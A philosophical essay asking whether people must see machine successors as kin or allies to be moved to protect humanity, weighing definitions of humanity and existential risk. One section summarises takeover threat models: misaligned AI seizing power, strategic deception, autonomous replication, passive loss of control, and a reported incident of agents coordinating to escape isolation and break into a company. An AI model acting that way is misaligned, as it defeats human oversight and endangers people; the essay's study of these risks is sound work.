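# Must People See Machine Successors as Kin or Allies to Be Moved to Protect Humanity from AI?

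## The question and the ideas it rests on

People who fear that artificial intelligence (AI) could end or take over the human future usually say they want to protect humanity. That aim presupposes some account of who belongs to humanity, but writers on the subject rarely give a detailed one. The philosopher Andrea Sauchelli writes in *Artificial Intelligence, Personal Ontology, and Existential Risks* (2025) that a workable conception of "us" has to be wide enough to include some of our descendants and narrow enough to exclude at least some dangerous forms of AI.

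There are reasons for both halves of the demand. Over a long enough time, our descendants may change so much that biologists would no longer class them as *Homo sapiens*. Sauchelli imagines environmental damage that leaves all our successors with new inheritable traits. They form a new species, yet they appreciate most of our cultural works, speak some of our languages and improve on our technology. He suspects that at least some people in the debate would deny that we had gone extinct, so a definition tied strictly to the species looks too narrow. But if humanity is defined by a similar mind and a shared culture instead, a capable enough machine might also qualify. "We" might then not count as extinct if only such machines survived, and an appeal to protect humanity would give no reason to resist that outcome.

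A *machine successor* is an artificial mind, or a society of them, that takes over humanity's leading place on Earth, whether or not humans survive. One proposal is that people come to regard such a successor as *kin*, meaning offspring or family by descent or culture. A more modest proposal is that they regard it as an *ally*, a party they cooperate with on agreed terms without sharing descent or all of their values. A much stronger claim would be that people *must* see machine successors in one of these two ways, because otherwise no appeal to protect humanity will move them or succeed.

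People who build AI already use the language of kinship. The Nation's *The "Merge" With AI Has Already Begun* quotes a 2017 blog post in which Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, wrote that "we will be the first species ever to design our own descendants". More recently he wrote that his company wants to build tools for people, "not entities to replace them". Others accept *successionism*, the view that it would be good, or at least acceptable, for AI to replace humanity. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) reports that such ideas have gradually gained momentum. Émile P. Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, objects that the label leaves out a larger group who reject successionism but still want posthumans to replace our biological species. This group wants the posthumans to be transformed humans, who have merged with machines or uploaded their minds to computers. So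 calling the successors "descendants" can mean either that they would extend us or that they would replace us.

The choice of definition also changes an appeal's *protected good*, meaning what it asks people to preserve. That might be the species, its culture, its values or its future potential. According to *Suicidal Compassion*, a critical essay from AI Frontiers, the Future of Humanity Institute sometimes used "x-risk" for threats to intelligent life that originated on Earth, including AIs, and "hx-risk" for threats to humans. A machine takeover that kills everyone could be an hx-risk without being an x-risk. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) likewise distinguishes the disappearance of the species from the destruction of humanity's future potential, since a civilisation might continue through descendants or other successors. It still classes biological extinction as an *existential*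 risk, a term that usually covers both human extinction and the permanent loss of most of the value the future could hold. It does so because it explicitly assumes that, in the scenarios it assesses, extinction would also eliminate the relevant prospects for humanity's future. Anyone who regards the machines as worthy heirs will reject that assumption.

### The argument that AI could displace humanity

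Dung (2024) argues in *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI* that by 2100 humanity will be capable of building AI that could permanently disempower it. If people can build such AI they will, because of incentives and coordination problems. Some of it will be misaligned, meaning it will pursue goals its designers did not intend, since alignment looks like a hard technical problem and many actors might build powerful systems. Taking power from humans is useful for many misaligned goals, so such AI will try to do it, and will succeed if it can. Sauchelli gives a shorter version of the argument and explains why great intelligence would not solve the problem. He defines a superintelligence as an artificial system whose capacity to achieve its ends far exceeds that of the most intelligent human beings, and argues that skill at achieving ends does not bring the capacity to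 avoid terrible ones. People could hardly stop such a system, and he adds that a system well short of superintelligence might be dangerous for similar reasons.

In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) graded 19 empirical studies of eight properties that would help an AI to escape control, among them strategic deception and autonomous replication. They judged loss of control "weakly plausible", which is a grade for the strength and direction of the evidence, not a probability. The experiments mostly pointed towards danger, but they used artificial settings that may not carry over to real use, and they tested systems from mid-2025 or earlier. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) describe an incident not covered by those studies. Roughly 1,200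 OpenAI agents, each meant to work in isolation on a security test, coordinated over a makeshift message board and broke into the company Hugging Face. This is good evidence that agents can work together to get around their limits, but much weaker evidence that any system would try to displace humanity. Chan and colleagues put "the marginalization or extinction of humanity" at the extreme end of what a loss of control could bring, and call the impacts they describe uncertain. Rose Hadshar concluded in 2023 that it is hard to be extremely confident either way, as quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026).

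AI could displace people without attacking them. The International AI Safety Report describes *passive* loss of control, in which people hand important decisions to AI because of competitive pressure or because they trust it, until the decisions become too complex or opaque for anyone to oversee. Uuk and colleagues leave these scenarios out of their grading. A machine successor that emerged through passive loss of control might never have been an enemy, so it would be harder to decide how to regard it than if it had won a war.

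### Three distinctions

Discussions of machine successors often confuse moral status with membership. *Moral status* means counting morally in one's own right. *Membership* means being one of "us", the group whose survival is at stake. Sauchelli points out that at least some animals arguably deserve moral recognition although they are not part of humanity, and he thinks the same could be true of AI systems if they develop a non-human form of consciousness or otherwise qualify. So a person can exclude machines from "humanity" without condoning their mistreatment, and can care about their welfare without agreeing to let them inherit the Earth. A machine could also be dangerous without having either moral status or membership. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* describes it as a common misconception that misaligned AI must be conscious to pose a threat.

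A reason that justifies an action also differs from a motive that moves someone to act. Someone may accept every argument that human extinction would be terrible and still do nothing about it, or may campaign against AI out of a dread they cannot defend. Appeals to kinship in this debate mix the two. In *'Humanity'*, Elizabeth Finneron-Burns considers why it should matter that humans, rather than machines, go on making discoveries and art. She borrows the philosopher Bernard Williams's contrast between value from the point of view of the cosmos and value to us. She suggests that who does these things may not matter from the cosmic point of view, but that we feel a kinship with our own kind, and that kinship matters to us.

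Sauchelli finds this unsatisfying. He argues that there ought to be a sufficiently strong motivation for letting such kinship matter before it can be a "properly motivating reason for rational practical choices", such as choosing one policy over another. His phrase combines two questions that need separating, whether the feeling moves people and whether it justifies their choices. Finneron-Burns's remark may well describe what moves many people. Even if it were true of everyone, it would leave open whether the feeling justifies anything, which belongs to a wider dispute over *partiality*, the extra weight that people give to those with whom they stand in some special relation. It matters just as much here that even a flawless justification for drawing the boundary around human beings would leave open whether it could move anyone to act, for example by writing to a legislator.

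Then there is the word "alien", which people apply to AI in two senses. It can mean a mind unlike ours, or it can mean someone whom a group treats as an outsider. Robin Hanson, in Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023), supplies a case of the second sense without the first. He imagines someone who argues that nobody should leave Earth, because space is bigger, its settlers would eventually dominate, and they might even kill everyone who stayed behind. The settlers in this story are people, with minds as familiar as anyone's. The speaker has made outsiders of them before any of them exists. (Hanson thinks the speaker is making a mistake and that many people make the same one about AI.)

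The opposite combination, a mind that far surpasses ours but is on our side, is just as easy to find. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks opinions about AI risk down into chains of reasoning, attributes to five speakers the idea that superintelligent AI would solve the existential threats humanity faces. In one chain, AI helps with problems that people can't yet solve, such as engineered pathogens, and so is more likely to save humanity from self-destruction than to cause it. Five speakers are no guide to public opinion, and their optimism may be misplaced. Their view still shows that whether people see a mind as strange doesn't determine whether they see it as an ally or an enemy. Evidence that AI systems think very differently from people would therefore settle only the first sense of "alien". How people should deal with those systems also depends on what goals the systems have and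 whether they keep agreements.

### What "requires" could mean

The claim that protecting humanity requires people to see machine successors as kin or allies can be read in at least three ways. Each reading needs a different kind of evidence, and a person could accept any one of them and reject the others.

On the *conceptual* reading, any definition of humanity that could motivate people must include machine successors. Finneron-Burns sets out a line of thought that supports this view, in order to resist it. Suppose that what people value in humanity is reason, culture and flourishing. Uploaded minds, or an AI that had become conscious, might carry on all of these after the last human had died, and it would then be hard to say what had been lost. Anyone who replies that these must belong to human bodies must explain why the bodies matter. If every such explanation fails, the only definitions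 that could still motivate people will be ones that include the machines.

Philosophical argument and test cases, such as the uploaded minds, bear on this reading. Because the claim covers every possible definition, one good counterexample would refute it, but the failure of any single candidate would prove little. A counterexample would be a definition that includes the descendants people care about, excludes dangerous machines, and draws a boundary that people have some reason to care about and could in fact be moved by. Surveys are less useful because they can show whether a proposed boundary fails to move people, but not that it is arbitrary.

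The *psychological* reading is a prediction that people will not act to protect humanity unless they identify with its machine successors. To *identify* with a group is to feel that it is one's own. This prediction could be false even if the conceptual claim is true, because many people act without any definition of humanity in mind. For example, a mother might join a protest because she is afraid for her children, without having decided whether an uploaded mind is one of us.

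Surveys and experiments could test the claim, though some results would count for much more than others. A correlation between warmth towards machines and willingness to act would not establish a requirement, because the same people might have acted anyway, or some third trait might explain both. An experiment that raised identification with machines and then found more action would show that identification helps. To show that it is necessary, a study would have to find that people who lack it do not act. A sizeable group who campaign, donate or vote to reduce AI risk while feeling no bond with any machine would count heavily against the claim. It also matters which group a study asks about, because identifying with all humanity differs from identifying with the machines that might follow it, and a result about the first does not carry over to the second. The measure of action matters too,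 because ticking a box marked "concerned" takes little effort.

On the *strategic* reading, efforts to protect humanity will fail unless people treat the machines as allies. This claim is about outcomes, so it could hold even if everyone were already highly motivated. People determined to defend humanity might treat every AI system as an enemy and bring on the conflict they feared. The strategic reading also requires less feeling than the psychological one, because a government can make and keep an agreement with a party its citizens regard as utterly foreign. Kinship would not be enough in any case, since relatives often fight, for example over an inheritance.

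Evidence about interaction bears on the strategic reading. Models of bargaining can show when two parties of unequal power do better by cooperating, and what each must be able to promise. The history of relations between human groups offers only loose analogies, since no human group could copy itself. The most direct evidence would come from observing what AI systems do when people offer them terms, and what they do when people only restrict them. That evidence would have to show that the systems can make a commitment and keep it once they no longer need to. Such tests face a limit that Uuk and colleagues describe for the most dangerous properties of AI, which is that responsible researchers may be unable to create realistic conditions for them at all. Experiments on weaker systems can be made safe, but the strategic claim concerns systems strong enough to take humanity's place.

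## Definitions of "humanity" and the minds each one admits

The plainest definition, which Finneron-Burns cites from the Cambridge English Dictionary, is that humanity is all living human beings collectively. Under this definition, no machine is part of humanity, whatever it thinks or feels, and humanity goes extinct when the last *Homo sapiens* dies. Scientists use "human" for the whole genus *Homo*, but ours is its only surviving species, so for now both readings pick out the same people.

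This definition is easy to apply, but Sauchelli's example of evolved descendants suggests that it is too narrow. In *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, Torres (2015) imagines that over millions of years natural selection turns us into a new species, *Gedanken experimentus*, which is wiser, cleverer and more altruistic than we are. It can build technologies that would destroy the universe, but it can also ensure that nobody ever uses them that way. If an existential risk is simply a risk to our species, the arrival of this new species is an existential catastrophe. Torres calls this the problem of good extinction.

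Finneron-Burns raises the opposite problem, with cases in which the species survives but something else seems to be lost. In *Last Man Standing*, a catastrophe leaves a few people, perhaps one man and one woman, who can feed themselves and have children but are too few ever to rebuild the population. In *The Stupid Virus*, a worldwide infection destroys people's ability to reason, and they live on without complex language, art or science. In *Hell on Earth*, a ruined climate or a world tyranny makes every human life wretched. She also borrows a case from the philosopher Johann Frick, in which each generation starts from scratch and never learns that earlier ones existed.

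These cases show that people who worry about extinction want more than living human bodies. Finneron-Burns says that nobody who works on existential risk would be content to hear that a few happy people had survived. It is less clear that humanity would have ended in all of these cases. She notes that flourishing might be part of what humanity is, or might only be what makes humanity valuable. For *Hell on Earth*, the second reading seems more natural, because if someone overthrew the tyranny, we would say they had saved humanity rather than brought it back.

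### Intelligent life, moral agents and sentient life

Greaves (2023) writes in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that the most-cited definition of existential catastrophe is probably the philosopher Nick Bostrom's. In 2013 Bostrom defined it as either "the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life" or a permanent and drastic loss of "its potential for desirable future development". He uses "humanity" to mean all Earth-originating intelligent life, because he sees no reason to think the biological concept of a species captures what we have reason to value.

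Suppose an AI plans better than any person but feels nothing and cares about nothing that anyone would recognise as good. It kills everybody and fills the galaxy with machinery. This AI is intelligent and came from Earth, but whether it is "life" is hard to say. A strict biological reading would exclude it, but would also exclude uploaded minds, which Bostrom is happy to include, so the word "life" can't be relied on to rule the AI out. Under Bostrom's definition, the outcome is a catastrophe because the future the AI creates is not "desirable", which leaves open whether the AI belongs to humanity.

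Much then depends on what counts as desirable. Torres describes a case in which someone uploads the mind of a religious extremist. The upload copies itself, and the copies make themselves superintelligent and destroy humanity. They then colonise space, grow enormously rich and live happily ever after. Earth-originating intelligent life continues with its potential intact, so no existential catastrophe has happened, at least by the measures of growth and technical progress that Torres attributes to transhumanists, who want people to use technology to move beyond human limits. Torres calls this the problem of bad extinction, and points out that Bostrom himself would count such a massacre as an existential catastrophe. Bostrom could do so consistently by denying that the extremists' future is desirable. But if others disagree about what is desirable, there is no fact that settles the question.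 Torres gives the example of an anarcho-primitivist, who thinks that life will reach its full potential when people go back to hunting and gathering.

Torres tentatively defines the group at risk as our current population "or any future population that we care about". This handles both problems, since we would welcome *Gedanken experimentus* but not the zealots. But the definition doesn't help someone decide whether to care about machine successors, because it includes them in the group at risk as soon as people care about them.

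Toby Ord, another philosopher, defines an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". He talks about humans because they are the only beings we know of that respond to moral reasons, and he adds that "humanity" should include any "new kinds of moral agents" we give rise to. Greaves treats this as essentially equivalent to Bostrom's definition. The two definitions agree on most cases but differ on the uncaring AI. A system that does not respond to moral reasons is not a moral agent, so Ord's definition excludes it from humanity, and nobody has to judge what it does with the galaxy. His wording doesn't mention feelings, so an AI that scrupulously followed moral arguments but experienced nothing would count as part of humanity, unless moral agency requires consciousness.

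Greaves arrives at her definition by revising the species definition in stages. Extinction has to be *premature*, since the universe will eventually become uninhabitable. If our descendants evolved into a distinct species, that would not "in and of itself be cause for concern". Nor would their leaving Earth, because physical location doesn't matter in itself. However, the survival of an unrelated alien civilisation would not make up for our loss. The best definition in terms of extinction is therefore something like the "premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life".

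She also says that replacement by AI need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view, meaning one that gives humans no extra weight for being human. Her condition is that the AI has the two properties she thinks make humans special, intelligence and sentience. This excludes an AI that feels nothing, but in a footnote she allows that even a takeover by such an AI might not be a catastrophe if it created large numbers of other beings with good lives. She values sentience because she values good lives, whether the AI or other beings have them.

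### Existential risk as lost value

People can also survive but lose nearly everything. Greaves gives the example of a totalitarian regime that uses advanced technology to keep permanent control of the world. To cover such cases, she prefers to define an existential catastrophe as an event that causes "the permanent loss of a large fraction of the expected value of humanity". Expected value is the average value of all possible futures, weighted by their probability.

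Let *E*(now) be the expected value of the future as things stand, *E*(*C*) its expected value if some event *C* happened, and *E*(*X*) its expected value if humanity went painlessly extinct at once. Setting aside the condition that the loss be permanent, *C* is an existential catastrophe if

*E*(now) − *E*(*C*) > *α* × (*E*(now) − *E*(*X*))

where *α* is a large fraction. Greaves suggests 90%, and says that 50% would also be reasonable.

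Suppose, for illustration, that the future is worth 100 as things stand and 0 if humanity dies out tomorrow, and that *α* is 90%. An AI takeover that leaves nobody to enjoy anything might reduce that value to 1, which would be a catastrophe by this definition. A takeover by AIs with rich and happy lives might reduce it only to 95, which would not be a catastrophe. Every human could die in both cases. Their deaths count in the sum, but the value of a long enough future outweighs them.

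The phrase "if *C* happened" also needs care. Suppose that a dictatorship has taken over with the help of powerful AI, and that only its inner circle knows it can never fall. When everyone else finds out, they expect a much worse future. Ordinary conditional probability would count this discovery as a catastrophe, although it only reveals one. Greaves instead uses a method called counterfactual imaging to ask what *C* would cause, so she places the catastrophe at the takeover. The same reasoning would apply to a passive loss of control to AI, which people might not notice for years.

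She doesn't think talk of "potential" adds anything to this. If potential meant the best future still possible, almost nothing could destroy it, since even a dictatorship with a 1% chance of falling would leave it intact. Once we consider how likely the good futures are, she argues, we are back at expected value.

On this approach, the definition of humanity still matters because it determines who dies in the imaginary extinction *X*. If machine successors were not part of humanity and would thrive without us, humanity's extinction would not destroy the good they did. Greaves uses "humanity" throughout to mean Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life, so her definition includes sentient machines.

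Other authors widen the definition of existential risk in different ways. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, as Sauchelli quotes them, equate it with the risk that humanity does not survive, and they count near-extinction and "loss of autonomy" as ways of not surviving. Humanity would not have survived in this sense if people lived in comfort under machines that made every decision. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* similarly considers biological survival, sufficient civilisational capacity and meaningful human agency. It adds that anyone who wants to let successors carry on humanity's prospects would first have to define continuity. *Beyond Humans*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues for extending the definition to all sentient life, which would change what people are trying to protect without counting other animals as human.

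### Human bodies

Finneron-Burns also asks what people should do if machines could carry on everything they value in humanity. Humans will almost certainly go extinct eventually, so perhaps we should concentrate on developing conscious superintelligence or mind uploading before then. She cites Derek Shiller, who argued in 2017 that we should engineer our own extinction to free resources for artificial minds with much better lives. The wide definitions remove one objection to his plan, that humanity would not survive it, but they don't entail that we should carry it out. Shiller also needs the premise that the artificial lives would be better and some reason to think it permissible to cause our own extinction for their sake.

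Finneron-Burns defines humanity as "human bodies with reason, culture, and flourishing", citing the kinship that people feel with their own kind. Because she requires reason, culture and flourishing, she concludes that humanity has ended in *Last Man Standing*, *The Stupid Virus* and *Hell on Earth*. Her definition also excludes uploads and AIs because they lack human bodies, even if they can do everything that people can.

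She accepts the consequence that it is no better for intelligent life to continue without humans than for humans to go extinct. Taken literally, this means a galaxy of conscious machines who make discoveries and enjoy their lives is no better than an empty one. She may mean only that nothing valuable about *humanity* would be left, which is much easier to believe. The stronger claim does not follow from her definition, because a being outside humanity can still have moral status.

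Evolved descendants are also a problem for her account. She uses "human" to mean *Homo sapiens*, so *Gedanken experimentus* would have the wrong bodies unless the word covered the whole genus. Another problem is that she treats humanity as separate from the individuals who make it up, so its good can conflict with theirs. In her example, climate policy might require people to accept much worse lives so that humanity lasts longer, and she isn't sure how to weigh the two.

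### What kind of thing a person is

Sauchelli instead asks what kind of thing each of us is, and then who else could be one of us. He discusses two popular answers. *Animalism* holds that we are biological organisms of the species *Homo sapiens*, while the *psychological approach* holds that we are minds or selves. If machines keep a person's body alive after all memory and experience have gone, the person still exists according to animalism but not according to the psychological approach. The two views also differ on imaginary brain transplants. Many people believe that they would go wherever their brain went, which suggests that they think of themselves as minds.

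Plain animalism, like the dictionary definition, excludes our evolved descendants. To include them, Sauchelli defines a property, H, which a being has if it is *Homo sapiens* or "any other kind of biological organism properly related to them". The proper relation may combine ancestry with culture, so that the new species can still appreciate and develop what we made. An animalist can then say that to be one of us is to be a living organism with H. Sauchelli calls this *H-animalism* and leaves open whether it is plausible, because a property defined by two alternatives, the second of them open-ended, may not be the sort that could determine our nature.

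No non-biological AI has H. If such machines took over and wiped us out or ruined our prospects, an H-animalist could therefore call it an existential catastrophe without first finding out whether the machines were conscious or kind. But uploads don't have H either, and neither do some people whom most of us would want to count. Sauchelli imagines that the environment deteriorates so badly that people can keep their brains working only by gradually replacing the rest of their bodies with non-biological parts. Even if they later returned to biological bodies, an H-animalist would have to say that humanity had gone extinct, because too little of the original organisms carried on. Sauchelli suspects that many people who worry about existential risk would disagree, and that they would do better to adopt the psychological approach.

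On that approach, H is at most something we happen to have. A mind that could survive uploading could lose H and continue to exist. So transhumanists cannot both expect to survive as software and define existential risk in terms of H.

Some supporters of the psychological approach think that the laws of nature allow minds like ours only in certain kinds of living tissue. Sauchelli offers them H*, which amends H to include "having a biological nervous system that supports specific required mental structures". A critic might object that what matters is the mind, not the nervous system that supports it. Sauchelli replies that these supporters may be content as long as H* picks out the right beings in the actual world. But H* could admit a superintelligent creature with the right consciousness and the right tissue. If such creatures eliminated every *Homo sapiens*, he says, this need not count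 as an existential risk to all of us.

Others are *functionalists*, who hold that a mental state depends on the role it plays and that many materials could support it. On their view, an AI with the right mental states may count as one of us, perhaps as one of our "exceptionally gifted brethren". Sauchelli is doubtful, because he isn't convinced that digital systems can have the kind of consciousness that characterises us. Whether an AI could be one of us then depends on an open question about consciousness, which warm feelings towards machines can't settle. The psychological approach also implies that if we are minds whose survival depends on continuous memory, an event that erased everyone's memories could be an existential catastrophe even if nobody's body died.

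### Similarity, or changes we could ratify

Uploads divide these views most sharply. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) raises the question of whether humanity would be extinct if only emulations of humans were still running. In *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, Mogensen (2023) describes a future with no human organisms but billions of emulated minds that originate from scans of *Homo sapiens* in the distant past, each with a psychology and a virtual body much like ours. He expects that many people would find this very different in value from what they usually imagine as extinction.

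Mogensen thinks the right definition of "humanity" depends on why we care about human survival, and he gives two options. People who want to conserve valuable things that already exist will probably define it by "mental and physical similarity to currently existing people". Their definition will leave out descendants whose minds or bodies have become radically unlike ours. Since similarity comes in degrees, they will also need to say how much is enough.

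People who care more about the values that govern the future can accept any change in minds and bodies, provided that it happens "for the right reasons". They might define humanity by whether we could *ratify* the transitions that lead from us to our successors, especially the changes in values. If our descendants gradually gave up some practice because they came to see that it was cruel, they could still pass this test even if their values ended up seeming foreign to us. A machine civilisation with exactly the same values would fail if it had begun by exterminating us. Other definitions also consider origins. H requires a proper relation to *Homo sapiens*, and Bostrom's and Greaves's definitions require life that began on Earth. But a machine civilisation that we built would meet the Earth requirement even if it exterminated us.

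The difficulty is deciding who does the ratifying. If each generation only has to approve the next step, a long series of small steps could lead anywhere, and a sufficiently persuasive AI might talk people into every one of them. If people alive today have to approve the whole series in advance, they will hold the future to values that Mogensen describes as "no doubt badly mistaken in various ways". An idealised judge who shared our concern for morality but had better information would avoid both problems, but people would disagree about what the judge would approve.

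### Five cases

The table below applies the definitions to five cases, and each cell shows whether humanity would still exist if only those beings were left. The evolved descendants have minds and a culture much like ours. The uploads keep the memories, values and consciousness of the people they came from. The conscious AIs began as software, grew up in human culture and can follow a moral argument. The uncaring AI outthinks everyone, experiences nothing and is indifferent to moral reasons. The human remnant consists of victims of *The Stupid Virus*. Several verdicts are extrapolations because the philosophers did not consider every case.

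| Definition | Evolved biological descendants | Uploaded humans | Conscious AIs from human culture | Capable AI that neither feels nor cares | Human remnant without reason or culture | What does the excluding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All living *Homo sapiens* | No | No | No | No | Yes | "*Homo sapiens*" |
| Bostrom: Earth-originating intelligent life | Yes | Yes | Yes, if machines can be "life" | Unclear, but a catastrophe either way | Doubtful, and a catastrophe either way | "Desirable" development |
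| Ord: humans and new moral agents | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, but with its potential gone | "Moral agents"; for the remnant, "potential" |
| Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Doubtful | "Sentient"; for the remnant, "intelligent" |
| Human bodies with reason, culture and flourishing | Unclear | No | No | No | No | "Human bodies"; for the remnant, the rest |
| H | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | "Biological organism" |
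| H* | Yes | No | No, without living tissue | No | Depends on how H* amends H | "Biological nervous system" |
| Psychological approach with functionalism | Yes | Yes | Possibly | No, if consciousness is essential | Depends on which mental states are essential | The required mental states |
| Similarity to present people | Yes, if close enough | Probably | Doubtful | No | Doubtful | Degree of likeness |
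| Changes we could ratify | Yes, if the changes pass | Yes, if the changes pass | Yes, if the changes pass | No | No | The route from us to them |

The definitions hardly differ in the column for the uncaring AI. If such a system killed everyone in the next few decades, that would count as the end of humanity under nearly all of them, and still as a catastrophe under Bostrom's. Mogensen similarly observes that the nearer the date we have in mind, the fewer hard cases we are likely to meet, and the more likely it is that the extinction of humanity and of *Homo sapiens* will be the same event. Someone who fears only an indifferent machine can therefore use almost any definition in the table.

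The definitions differ on whether conscious AIs count as part of humanity, but consciousness does not make a machine safe. The extremist uploads in Torres's story have feelings and may have elaborate moral views. Someone who fears such machines but accepts one of the wider definitions may not be able to object that they would end humanity. She can still object, on any of the definitions, that they would murder eight billion people.

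A definition of humanity that sorts beings by their ancestry, material or mental life will tend to go wrong somewhere if it is meant to exclude the dangerous ones, because whether they are dangerous depends on what they want and what they can do. For example, if we counted copying a brain as a way of having offspring, a definition based on descent would admit uploads and evolved descendants while excluding every AI that people build from scratch. But it would also admit the extremists, who descend from us in that sense.

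H excludes more than it needs to. It admits evolved descendants but excludes all non-biological machines, including any that are harmless. It also excludes uploads, which will matter a good deal to people who hope to become one. For people who don't, the exclusion will matter very little, and H is a candidate counterexample to the claim that any definition of humanity able to motivate people must include machine successors. It would succeed as a counterexample only if these people also had some reason to care whether their successors are living organisms.

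## What reasons people have to care whether humanity survives

People who don't count machines as part of humanity still need a reason to mind if machines replace all humans. Philosophers have suggested several, and a machine successor could satisfy some much better than others.

### Loyalty to the species

Bernard Williams (2006), in *The Human Prejudice*, defends giving human beings special weight because they are human. He argues that the universe has no point of view, so nothing can be important or unimportant to it. He thinks Bertrand Russell, who dwelt on how tiny the Earth is, was muddled, because feeling insignificant to the universe still assumes that it has a point of view. In his view, when people treat a human life as more important than an animal's, they need only mean that human beings matter more to *us*.

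Critics reply that a preference without a reason is just a prejudice. They think "because she's human" is no better a reason to favour someone than "because he's white" is to give someone a job. Williams answers that racists, when challenged, rarely stop at the person's race. They go on to say something about intelligence or character that would at least be relevant if it were true. People who say "it's a human being" don't add anything further. If we hear that human beings are in a burning building, we send help without asking how clever or self-aware they are. Williams admits that this difference doesn't settle the matter, since a critic can say that the prejudice must run very deep if we can't produce even bad arguments for it.

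Williams therefore asks what the critics would put in its place. His main opponent is Peter Singer, who thinks killing someone is especially serious because the victim is self-aware, rational or autonomous, and that we should check for these powers in each individual. Williams asks why such powers should count if being human doesn't. If they count because we prize them, we prize human beings too. If they count because a world containing them is simply better, the argument again relies on importance to the cosmos.

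Singer, a utilitarian, would say instead that suffering is what ultimately matters. On this view, we can correct our selective sympathies by imagining an impartial observer who takes in all the world's suffering equally. Williams replies that nobody could endure this for even a few seconds, and that anyone who acted on what they had seen would annihilate the planet. This is probably his weakest step. Singer and the philosopher Julian Savulescu have both complained that Williams attacks a straw man, because his observer registers only suffering. An observer who also registered happiness might want to keep the planet.

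The last part of the essay, a story about aliens, bears most directly on machine successors. Williams's aliens are benevolent, reasonable and moderately good-looking. They are much better than we are at running peaceful societies, and they have found that too much cultural independence or pride in one's species makes a society unstable. So they will painlessly rid us of our prejudices and, as far as necessary, of our cultural peculiarities. Some people collaborate with them, while others resist under the banner "Defend humanity".

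Williams says the resisters are making an ethical appeal, much as Basque separatists do when they defend Basque identity. The appeal rests on loyalty to one's species, an ethical concept he thinks we already use all the time. We have never had to spell it out because no other creature on Earth can appeal to its own species in return.

Williams then challenges the collaborators, who rely on principles they share with the aliens. Suppose the aliens, who know our history well, conclude that our prejudices are beyond reform and that this part of the universe will never improve until they remove us. The collaborators might have to agree. If they hesitated, they couldn't be sure that their hesitation wasn't another self-serving prejudice. Williams thinks the only question left at this point is "Which side are you on?"

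The story would work equally well with AI in place of the aliens, and would then resemble a passive loss of control. Williams remarks that anyone who thought the only question was how *we* should treat *them* would have seriously underestimated the problem. He also doubts that shared principles would tell two very different species how to live together, and suggests that the best they could manage might be a non-aggression pact and some distance. Loyalty to humanity, as he describes it, is therefore compatible with reaching an agreement with the other side, and doesn't depend on seeing them as kin.

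Singer replies that people in wars and ethnic conflicts also ask Williams's question, to make doubters look like traitors. He answers that one should side with whoever is in the right. If loyalty to a race can't excuse wronging outsiders, neither can loyalty to a species.

He is right about that, and Williams himself mentions the lies and violence that often go with group loyalty. But loyalty justifies only some things. A mother may rescue her own child from a fire before a stranger's, but she may not kill the stranger's child for its kidneys. Williams also observes that many people distrust group loyalty in the powerful and respect it, up to a point, in subordinate groups. Humanity would be the subordinate group if it faced a successor strong enough to rule it.

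Singer's comparison is stronger in cases where nobody attacks anyone. Suppose people gradually choose to stop having children and leave the Earth to machines they like. Someone who objected only that the new inhabitants weren't human would sound uncomfortably like a man who dreads that his race will disappear through intermarriage. Most of us think that man would lose nothing worth keeping. To show that the first objection is better than his, one would have to identify something valuable that would disappear with human beings, and repeating that they are "us" doesn't do that.

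### Whether kinship needs a further reason

Finneron-Burns draws on Williams to explain why human bodies belong in her definition of humanity, but she takes his idea further than he does. He is discussing whom we rescue and whose side we take. He doesn't say that a proof or a symphony matters less to us if something nonhuman produced it, and people who love their families don't usually think that only their relatives can write good books. Kinship explains why we would want humans to be among those who make discoveries, but it doesn't show that discoveries by anyone else would be worthless.

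Sauchelli raises a more basic objection, that kinship needs a sufficiently strong motivation behind it. Whether he is right depends on what he is asking for, which a distinction from Williams's other work helps clarify.

Someone has an *internal* reason to do something if she could decide to do it by deliberating soundly from her existing motives, including loyalties and projects as well as desires. An *external* reason would apply to her whatever her motives were. Williams's example is Owen Wingrave, from a story by Henry James, whose family insist that he has a reason to join the army because his forefathers were soldiers. Owen hates everything about military life. If nothing he cares about could lead him to enlist, the reason his family claim he has must be external. Williams doubted that there are any external reasons. On his view, the family can call Owen ungrateful or wish he were different,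 but they can't truthfully say that he has a reason to enlist.

If Sauchelli means that the feeling of kinship is too weak to move people, evidence about how they behave could refute him. If he wants a justification that would hold even for someone who felt no kinship, he is asking for an external reason. If Williams is right, nobody can supply one, for kinship or for preventing suffering, so the lack of one would count no more against kinship than against anything else people care about. Many philosophers reject Williams's account of reasons, and Savulescu objects that Williams's defence of the human prejudice relies on it. Those who reject the account can still ask why kinship should matter to someone who doesn't feel it.

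Even Williams would accept a more modest demand, that sound deliberation not depend on false beliefs. In another of his examples, a man who wants gin has no reason to drink the glass of petrol he mistakes for gin. We can test kinship in the same way. If a woman feels close to human beings and distant from machines only because she believes that machines can't feel, she will lose this reason to care whether humanity survives if the belief turns out to be false. But if she values a life that involves being born, getting hungry and growing old among others who do the same, she could learn that a machine is conscious and still have her reason.

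Kinship can therefore justify a choice to someone who feels it and would still feel it if she knew the facts. That is enough for her own choices, such as which charity to support. Policies are harder to justify this way because they also bind people who don't share the feeling. A successionist who would be glad to see machines replace us is in Owen's position, and telling him that we are his family may achieve just as little. Anyone who wants to persuade him will have to start from something else he cares about.

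### Projects that depend on later generations

He may care, for example, about his own work. Samuel Scheffler (2012), in *The Afterlife*, argues that much of what we value depends on other people living after us. Scheffler asks us to imagine that we will each live a normal life span, but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after our death. He expects that few of us would be indifferent because we wouldn't be there, which suggests that we care about more than our own experiences. We want the particular things we value to last, so he also doubts that we would decide whether to be sorry by weighing the joy the asteroid would prevent against the suffering.

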